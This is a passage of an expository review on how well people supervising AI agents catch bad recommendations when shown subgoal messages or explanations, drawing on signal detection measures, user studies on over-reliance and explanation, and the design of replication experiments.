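The formula also assumes that good and bad recommendations produce bell-shaped distributions of evidence in the user's mind, with equal spread. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which deals with systems that explain their product recommendations, uses a score without this assumption. It is called A′ and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. When the hit rate H is at least as high as the false-alarm rate F, the standard formula is

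A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)].

The values for the three rows of the table are 0.72, 0.85 and 0.73, the same pattern as with d′. If the two scores showed different patterns, the experimenter would have reason to doubt the assumption.

#### What explanations do to discrimination and bias

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that advice can change people's bias without changing their discrimination. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Here a hit meant detecting a theme that was present. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their c was 0.19 lower than that of a group without AI, and 0.34 lower when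 the recommendation came with an explanation.

A fifth group explored the evidence with the system's help but received no recommendation. They took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation, and their c did not differ significantly from the no-AI group's. The experiment wasn't about subgoals, but it suggests another condition for a study of them. The display could show the agent's subgoal next to the main alternatives, without marking which one the agent prefers, and ask the user to choose.

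Berger and colleagues looked at much more data, covering over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, news headlines, hotel reviews and similar cases with an AI system's advice. They counted only cases in which the person had at first disagreed with the AI. This is a stricter test than the kitchen's, because someone who follows advice that matches her own opinion hasn't shown that she can judge it. People switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. By the formula, these averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of 0.6, so people were reluctant to change their minds and not very good at knowing when they should.

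The researchers compared this with a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's advice. If a person and the AI disagree, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie. The second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, and against it 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, hardly better than before, but a c of −0.3, which reflects a shift towards siding with the AI. Since the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases, this shift raised overall accuracy by 4.45 percentage points. It would have lowered accuracy if the AI had usually been wrong when people disagreed with it.

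Four of the ten sets also included people who saw explanations, in 16 conditions. Explanations produced no clear overall improvement in discrimination. If the kitchen result holds up, subgoal labels improved discrimination where explanations in these studies mostly did not. That may be because users can check the name of a meal against the list of orders, whereas a heat map or a highlighted word shows what influenced the AI but not whether it is right. It may also be because the errors in the kitchen were so easy to expose.

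### Other objective measures

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on asking people how good an explanation is, and should measure what the explanation enables people to do. They compare several tasks that could measure this. Participants can predict the agent's next action, next subgoal or overall goal, or work out what would have to change for the agent to act differently. When people and agents work together, researchers can measure the team's score or count how often the person and the agent get in each other's way. Researchers can also record how long people take, which is easy but very noisy.

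These tasks need some adjustment for subgoal messages. If the message is "west door" and the experimenter asks for the courier's subgoal, the participant only has to read it out. Asking for the courier's next subgoal is a fairer test of her understanding.

Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal, and suggest that researchers may have to label it by hand. Determining the subgoal is easier with hierarchical agents, because the upper level's choice is recorded. If replacing that choice with another changes the agent's behaviour as expected, the experimenter can treat the recorded choice as the true subgoal.

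Predicting an agent's choices and catching its mistakes are different skills. A user who knows that the courier always goes west would get full marks on a prediction task, even if she wrongly thinks west is the best route. Another user may see that the west door is wrong but fail to predict that the courier will go there, since she wouldn't have gone there herself. To test whether people can supervise an agent, researchers have to ask them whether its choices are good. Solomon and colleagues did this when they asked people to pick the better of two agents.

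Prediction tasks are still useful for finding out why an explanation fails. In Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, random guesses would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
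| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Participants who saw the summary of expected rewards did well on only one of the four goals, losing a life. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the minus signs without understanding anything else. On the other three goals, their answers were close to chance. If the researchers had tested only the easiest goal, this explanation would have seemed to work. A study of bad recommendations that uses only one kind of error could mislead in the same way.

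For each of the four goals, people shown the heat map most often chose one particular wrong answer. For example, they took the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots. Random guessing wouldn't produce this pattern, so the heat map must have misled them. An average close to chance can hide a misleading explanation, which is a reason to publish the wrong answers as well as the number of right ones.

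When participants saw only a description of the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although both were correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is pursuing a sensible goal, but say that this needs more research. If they are right, users who see only an agent's movements will tend to assume it has a good reason for them even when it doesn't, which would be an argument for telling users the subgoal.

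### The search for a replication

As of October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the kitchen experiment, and no study has measured how often people reject a trained hierarchical agent's bad choices with and without seeing its subgoals. The closest is Fernandes and Sardinha's trial, which used a trained cooking agent but gave participants no recommendations to reject.

*ACTER*, the 2024 study of simulated car crashes, came closer to measuring whether people detect mistakes, though it didn't involve a hierarchy. Its counterfactual explanations helped people no more than explanations that only identified the actions responsible for a crash. Both groups received an explanation, so the result doesn't show whether either kind was better than none.

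### What a test on a trained agent must add

#### Errors that the agent makes by itself

A trained agent's own errors come from gaps in its training, so they may look far more reasonable than an action swapped in from a later meal. To use them in an experiment, the researcher first has to find them. The agent's value estimates can't be used to find them, because the mistake is usually in those estimates.

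In a simulator, the researcher can return to a recorded state, force the agent to take each available option in turn, let it continue as usual, and average the total reward over many runs. The differences between these averages estimate the value gap. If the total reward varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, 200 runs per option give each difference a standard error of √(2 × 4²/200) = 0.4 points. That is precise enough to recognise the courier's 3-point mistake, but not to classify a choice with a gap of half a point.

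The option with the highest average leads partly by luck, and luck accounts for more of the lead when there are more options. The researcher should therefore use half of the runs to pick the best option and the other half to measure the gap. If it is still unclear which option is best, the researcher should leave that choice out of the experiment, because there is no correct answer to compare the user's with.

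If 3 per cent of a good agent's choices are bad, a participant who watches 100 of them will see only about three bad ones. To show participants more, the researcher can collect bad choices from thousands of recorded episodes and build a set in which, say, a third are bad. This may make participants more suspicious, so their bias towards accepting or rejecting recommendations may not be the same in normal use. A smaller group should supervise the agent at its natural error rate to measure the difference.

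#### Several types of error

The set should contain enough examples of each type of failure to calculate separate avoidance rates, because an overall average could be misleading. Suppose that subgoal messages raise avoidance from 30 to 70 per cent for wrong subgoals but lower it from 30 to 20 per cent for bad execution, because the correct subgoal name reassures people. With equal numbers of both, average avoidance rises from 30 to 45 per cent. If nine out of ten of the agent's real mistakes are bad execution, it falls from 30 to 25 per cent. A designer therefore needs to know how common each type is in the agent that people will use.

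The test should also include wrong subgoals that vary in how hard they are to spot. For some, the screen should show everything the user needs, as in the kitchen example. For others, spotting the mistake should require a fact that only some participants have been told, such as that the west gate is locked. If the message helps only those participants, then users need both the subgoal's name and that knowledge to spot the mistake, and there is no point in showing the name to users who lack the knowledge.

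#### Misleading subgoals

Some participants should see subgoals other than the ones the agent is pursuing. This would show how much harm an unfaithful explanation does and whether people use the content of the message. In the courier's case, the user would have to decide before the robot moves off, because east and west are easy to tell apart once it is moving.

| What the robot is about to do | What the display shows | What a user who relies on the display does |
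|---|---|---|
| Go to the west door (bad) | "West door" | Stops it, correctly |
| Go to the west door (bad) | "East door" | Lets it make the mistake |
| Go to the east door (good) | "East door" | Lets it go, correctly |
| Go to the east door (good) | "West door" | Stops it for no reason |

Suppose users avoid 30 per cent of bad choices without a message, 60 per cent with a true one and 15 per cent with a false one. If a share q of the messages about bad choices is true, average avoidance is 60q + 15(1 − q) per cent, which exceeds 30 per cent only if q is more than a third. False messages about good choices would cause unnecessary interventions, which would raise the required share. The researcher should tell participants about the false messages after the experiment.

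Another group should see messages of similar length that contain no information, such as "Drive west, as the current plan requires." People may look more carefully at a recommendation just because a sentence appears next to it. One study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed had a similar condition, in which the AI's prediction came with a random heat map. If uninformative messages raise avoidance of bad recommendations as much as subgoals do, the increase doesn't come from naming the subgoal.

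#### What users would have done anyway

In a sequential task, it is hard to know whether the user rejected a recommendation because of the message or because she already had other plans. The researcher can't just compare her with someone who has no adviser, because after a few different actions the two are in different situations. One solution is to pause the task at the same recorded states for every participant and ask each what she would do before showing her the agent's choice. Her answer also shows whether she can rank the options without help. Pausing at every decision would turn the task into a questionnaire, so it is better to pause at a random selection of decisions.

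When a participant rejects the agent's choice, she should also have to name a replacement, and the researcher should record its value. The time of her decision matters too, because a late correction recovers fewer points than an early one, even though both count as avoiding a bad choice. Weighting each correction by the points it recovers gives a score that reflects this difference.

#### Enough participants

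An experiment needs about 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Five groups (no message, the action alone, a true subgoal, a false one and an uninformative message) would therefore need about 320 participants, roughly three times as many as in the kitchen experiment. Measuring the effect on each type of error separately would require more participants, or more decisions from each. The researcher should also choose the main comparison in advance, because with this many groups and error types, a difference could easily be significant by chance.

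## How skill, workload and trust change the effect

Even a large experiment can miss an effect if messages help some users and hinder others, because the gains and losses cancel out in the average. The effect could depend on how well users know the task, how busy they are and how readily they believe the agent. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked alongside an agent or predicted its behaviour, so it applies only indirectly to people who supervise one.

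### The Overcooked trial

Fernandes and Sardinha tested messages from a trained hierarchical agent on 38 people, who each played four 80-second rounds with it. Fourteen received no messages, 14 read short on-screen messages such as "I want to put onion in pot", and 10 heard the same messages.

The average score was 125.00 without messages and 114.17 with them (p = .136). If a soup earns 20 points, as it did in the agent's training, the gap is about half a soup. A 95 per cent interval calculated from the published figures runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4. The messages are unlikely to have raised scores by much, but they may have lowered them considerably.

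The difference amounts to 0.51 standard deviations (d = 0.51). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent threshold, an experiment needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ 0.51² ≈ 60

people in each of two groups. A small correction, needed because the experimenter has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, raises this to about 62 per group, or 124 in all. With 14 people in one group and 24 in the other, the trial had only about a 30 per cent chance. The researchers had aimed for 30 participants because they expected a large effect, and they acknowledge that the trial was too small for the one they found. Speech and text differed by just 0.14 standard deviations, which would take about 800 people per group to detect.

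Players who heard the messages improved fastest, by 11.20 points per round, compared with 8.00 for those who read them and 5.39 for those who had none. These differences weren't significant either (p = .236). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may help people adapt to the agent even if they don't raise the final score. But if all the groups finish at about the same level, the group that improves fastest must have started lowest. Over four rounds, the gap between 11.20 and 5.39 adds up to about 17 points. The spoken messages may have taught players something or distracted them in the first round. Having everyone play a round without messages first would help to distinguish these explanations.

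Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later rounds, so they were in effect playing without them for part of the trial. Nobody in the speech group reported this. Spoken messages are harder to miss, which also makes their errors more obvious. The speech group tended to rate the agent as less humanlike and less trustworthy, though again not significantly. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect this was due to mismatches caused by the agent's changes of subtask. A supervisor has good reason to lower her trust in an agent that keeps dropping its stated subgoals.

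Because players couldn't overrule the agent, the scores measure teamwork and don't show whether the messages would help someone catch bad choices.

### Novices and experts

Fernandes and Sardinha's participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so the trial can't show how the messages affect beginners. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) compared faster and slower players of Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. Their robot teammate followed two small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. The robot used one tree to estimate what the human was doing and the other to choose its own next job based on that estimate. The researchers call this policy hierarchical, but they designed it by hand, and its upper level doesn't choose subgoals the way HA²'s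 does.

The study compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation. One was a status message, a short phrase giving the trees' current output, which is the more similar of the two to a subgoal message. The other displayed the trees themselves, with the active branches highlighted.

In one study, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about it every two minutes. Status messages and full trees both improved their understanding of how the robot made its decisions, but only the full trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. A status message gives the robot's current job but not the conditions under which it would switch to another.

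In another study, 30 people each built an 89-part house in Minecraft with the robot, which could fetch and craft materials but couldn't build. They had first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, though everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Novices finished sooner with status messages than with no explanation or with the full trees. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only how the robot chose its own actions.

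Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a fairly accurate idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it took more attention than it was worth. The experienced players' lower scores in the Overcooked trial fit this explanation, but may well be due to chance. The evidence for the split is also modest, because the groups were small and the researchers divided the participants only after seeing the data. But participants did the solo build before they saw any messages, so the messages can't have influenced who counted as an expert.

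If the effect is real, an average over all users could easily hide it. Suppose status messages save each novice 60 seconds and slow each expert down by 40. With 13 novices and 17 experts, the average saving is (13 × 60 − 17 × 40) ÷ 30, or about 3 seconds, and the messages would seem to have no effect.

The pattern might reverse when users have to catch the agent's mistakes. An expert builder needs little help to play well, but a supervisor has to know the building to object when the courier announces "west door". The participants in Das and colleagues' kitchen study were new to the task, but an on-screen list of orders showed them which meal was due. Without such a list, subgoal messages may help experienced supervisors most, even if the same people find them a nuisance as teammates. An experiment could test this by recruiting both experienced and inexperienced users and measuring avoidance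 and conformance separately for each group.

Workload complicates the comparison because people in both games had to read or listen while they were playing. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant difference in workload between the groups in their questionnaires, but they had so few participants that they could have missed one. A supervisor whose only job is to watch the agent has more attention to spare than someone who is also playing, though a supervisor monitoring five robots may have less. To measure the effect of workload, researchers could show people the same bad choices with and without a second task and compare how many they miss.

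### Explanations people like and explanations that help

If users can choose their own display, the one they like best may not be the one that helps them most, as with the ratings in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave 231 people an explanation of how a simulated car drives on a highway. The explanations all described the same policy, but some were decision trees, and others were computer code, plain text or simplified text.

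Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next. They did this once before they had the explanation and once with it, and each time they gave their confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1. Their score was

score = Σ c_after × δ_after − Σ c_before × δ_before,

where c is the confidence and δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone first gets two of the four right, always with a confidence of 0.6, and then gets three right with a confidence of 0.8. Her total rises from 0 to 1.6, so her score is 1.6. If she still gets two right but is now fully confident, her score is 0, because her confident mistakes cancel out her confident successes. This is a sensible way to score supervisors too, since one who is unsure can look again before letting a choice pass.

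After adjusting for other differences between participants, people given the decision tree answered about 1.3 more questions correctly than people given the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people given the plain text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. People with little computer science experience did relatively better with the simplified text than others did, so the best format depended partly on the reader.

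A subgoal message is far shorter than any of these texts, so the study doesn't show that a tree would work better. But it suggests that a designer should let users try several displays and measure how well they judge the agent with each before asking which they prefer.

Before predicting the agent's behaviour, everyone watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended in a crash for some people and at a finish line for others. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent, but they predicted its behaviour about as well as the others. So a user who has just seen an agent fail may want to overrule it more often without being any better at judging when to.

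*ACTER*, the 2024 study of simulated car crashes, found a similar mismatch between confidence and ability. Sixty people without special expertise each studied ten crashes. Half learned which earlier action could have been changed, and the other half also learned what the car should have done instead. They all then judged nine new crashes without being shown any explanation.

| | Action to change, without a replacement | Action to change and its replacement |
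|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.22% | 42.59% |
| Found a way to prevent the crash | 18.5% | 17.03% |

The second group did no better, but rated their explanations as more useful and more detailed. They also reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = .034). In supervision, more confidence without more skill is harmful if it leads users to stop checking the agent or to overrule its good choices.

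Participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, whereas a subgoal message appears at the moment of the choice, but the message usually contains less information than a full counterfactual. If people can't find the right correction in four out of five cases even after studying ten worked examples, a designer shouldn't assume that they will find one after reading a subgoal such as "west door".

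### Whether to state the goal outright

In Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people misidentified the agent's goal nearly half the time even with the best explanation, a video of a similar moment. They were often confident in their wrong answers. When shown a description of the agent's next action, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only 61 of those (28 per cent) were right, barely better than guessing. With the video, 57 per cent of confident answers were right. Age, education and previous knowledge of AI or the game did little to predict who would do well, although experience did make a difference in Minecraft.

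Goals that call for similar behaviour were especially hard to tell apart. People who watched the video often thought an agent trained to eat dots was pursuing energy pills and ghosts. An agent may take the same route towards any of these, just as the courier behaves the same way for its first two minutes whether it is going to the dock or the west door.

All this favours stating the goal directly when the system has a record of it. If the upper level has chosen "west door", making the user infer this from a video or a heat map adds work and may lead to errors. The message must still be accurate, since a false one could give a user who was only unsure a wrong belief about the goal.

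The comparison with hierarchical agents is limited because each Ms. Pac-Man agent had one goal for the whole game, while a hierarchical agent may change its subgoal every few seconds. Nobody in the experiment saw the goal stated, so the results can't show how much stating it would improve people's decisions.

### Over-reliance and verification

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, so it shows up as low avoidance.

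Explanations can make this worse. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which simply adding an explanation made people trust a recommendation more, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. "Drive west for the west door" might have that effect because it sounds more considered than "drive west", even to someone who knows nothing about the west door.

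Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their main example is a program that judges whether a maze has a path through it. If the program only answers "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also highlights a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall.

The benefit can be large even when the program is worse than the user. Suppose every maze has a way through, the program finds a valid path in 70 per cent of them, and the user alone would solve 80 per cent. She accepts the valid paths and solves the remaining 30 per cent of mazes herself. If those mazes are no harder for her than the others, she gets 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 94 per cent right. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

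To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judge that the explanation didn't allow people to verify the answer. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced the AI. People didn't achieve complementary performance in 21 of these 24 tasks, and in the other three they did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. They achieved complementary performance in all five tasks where they could verify the answer. The pattern is striking, but it includes only five such tasks, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. Berger and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis, which found no clear overall benefit from explanations, is consistent with this pattern.

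Users can check a meal's name in the kitchen experiment as quickly as they can check a path in a maze, but they learn less from it. A valid path proves that the maze can be solved, while an invalid one doesn't prove that it can't, since there may be another path. A wrong meal name, by contrast, is strong evidence against the recommendation, but the right name doesn't prove that the recommendation is good.

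Fok and Weld also think that whether an explanation reflects how the AI really reached its answer is largely irrelevant to the quality of decisions. That makes sense for a maze, where a valid path works however the program found it. It doesn't hold for an agent that acts by itself, because the user wants to know where the courier is going. If the courier shows the subgoal "east door" but is about to drive west, the subgoal is worthless to her, even if the east door would be a good choice.

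### When a subgoal is easier to judge than an action

Showing subgoals helps users verify an agent's choices only if they can rank subgoals more easily than actions, as they can with the courier. If the courier drives west for ten seconds and then turns round, it loses 20 seconds, or a third of a point. If it carries on to the west door, it loses 3 points. The first ten seconds look the same in both cases, so users can't tell how bad the move is until they know the subgoal.

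She may not need to know much to judge the subgoal either. The west door is worth 9 points if the gate is open and 5 if it is locked, and the east door is worth 8. If she thinks the gate is locked with probability q, she expects the west door to be worth

9(1 − q) + 5q = 9 − 4q,

which is less than 8 as soon as q exceeds 1/4. She can object to "west door" on a fairly weak suspicion about the gate, without planning the route or estimating any travel times herself, as long as she knows roughly how the two doors compare on a normal day.

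Ranking subgoals is likely to be easier under the following conditions:

- There are only a few subgoals, but many ways to carry out each of them.
- The user's knowledge concerns places, orders or deadlines rather than movements.
- She has something to compare the subgoal with, such as a list of meals and their delivery times.
- The subgoal's value doesn't depend much on how skilfully the agent pursues it.

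Actions are easier to judge when their harm is immediate. A user who sees the courier driving towards a person doesn't need to know its destination, and reading it would waste time. She may also find it easier to judge a movement than a subgoal whose benefits come much later, such as charging now to save time on tomorrow's deliveries.

In Overcooked, there is little difference between a subtask and the movement that carries it out. A subtask such as "pick up onion from dispenser" takes a few seconds, and a player who sees the agent walking to the dispenser can often guess it. To judge whether either the subtask or the movement is a good choice, she has to know what is in the pots and what she intends to do next. This may be one reason the messages didn't raise scores, though the trial didn't test it.

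To find out whether users can judge subgoals more easily than actions, designers can extend the test of whether users can rank subgoals. At the same moments in a recording, half of the users choose between two subgoals and the other half between two actions. If the users choosing between subgoals aren't right more often, showing subgoals is unlikely to help users catch bad choices.

### Reviewing a language model's plan

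In He and colleagues' 2025 study of an assistant based on a language model, participants mostly missed the assistant's mistakes, although conditions for catching them should have been good. Such assistants often show their whole plan before they start, so the user has plenty of time to read it and isn't playing a game at the same time. The table shows the results for the 63 people who saw each plan but could neither edit it nor step in while the assistant carried it out.

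| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, the participants trusted 87 per cent of the correct plans and 86 per cent of the flawed ones, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.06, or practically zero. The comparison is rough because the flawed plans were for different tasks from the correct ones. Some of the trust in the flawed plans was also reasonable, since the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw. But nine in ten people also trusted the currency plan, which never worked.

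The trip to Japan went wrong for another reason. The plan was correct, but while carrying it out, the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users couldn't see this from the plan. Another group saw the same plans but could also approve or change each action as the assistant worked. They got the trip right 23 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent, but most still let the wrong itinerary through.

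Being able to check each action also didn't make people better judges of the results. Across the six tasks, their trust in the outcome was justified about 65 per cent of the time, whether or not they could step in, but checking demanded more effort. People with more experience of automatic assistants tended to judge the results slightly less well (correlation −0.20), as did people who were generally inclined to trust technology (−0.17). Familiarity with this kind of tool may make users comfortable with it without making them more careful.

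The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now outdated. A current model would probably write fewer flawed plans, but the study gives no reason to think people would be better at spotting the remaining ones.

The trip request included travel dates, a list of sights, a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October and a limit of 10,000 yen a night for hotels. A step such as "choose an itinerary" gives the user nothing to compare with these requirements. The verification argument suggests that a display could help by putting each requirement next to the matching entry in the chosen itinerary, so that the user could check them one at a time. He and colleagues didn't test such a display.
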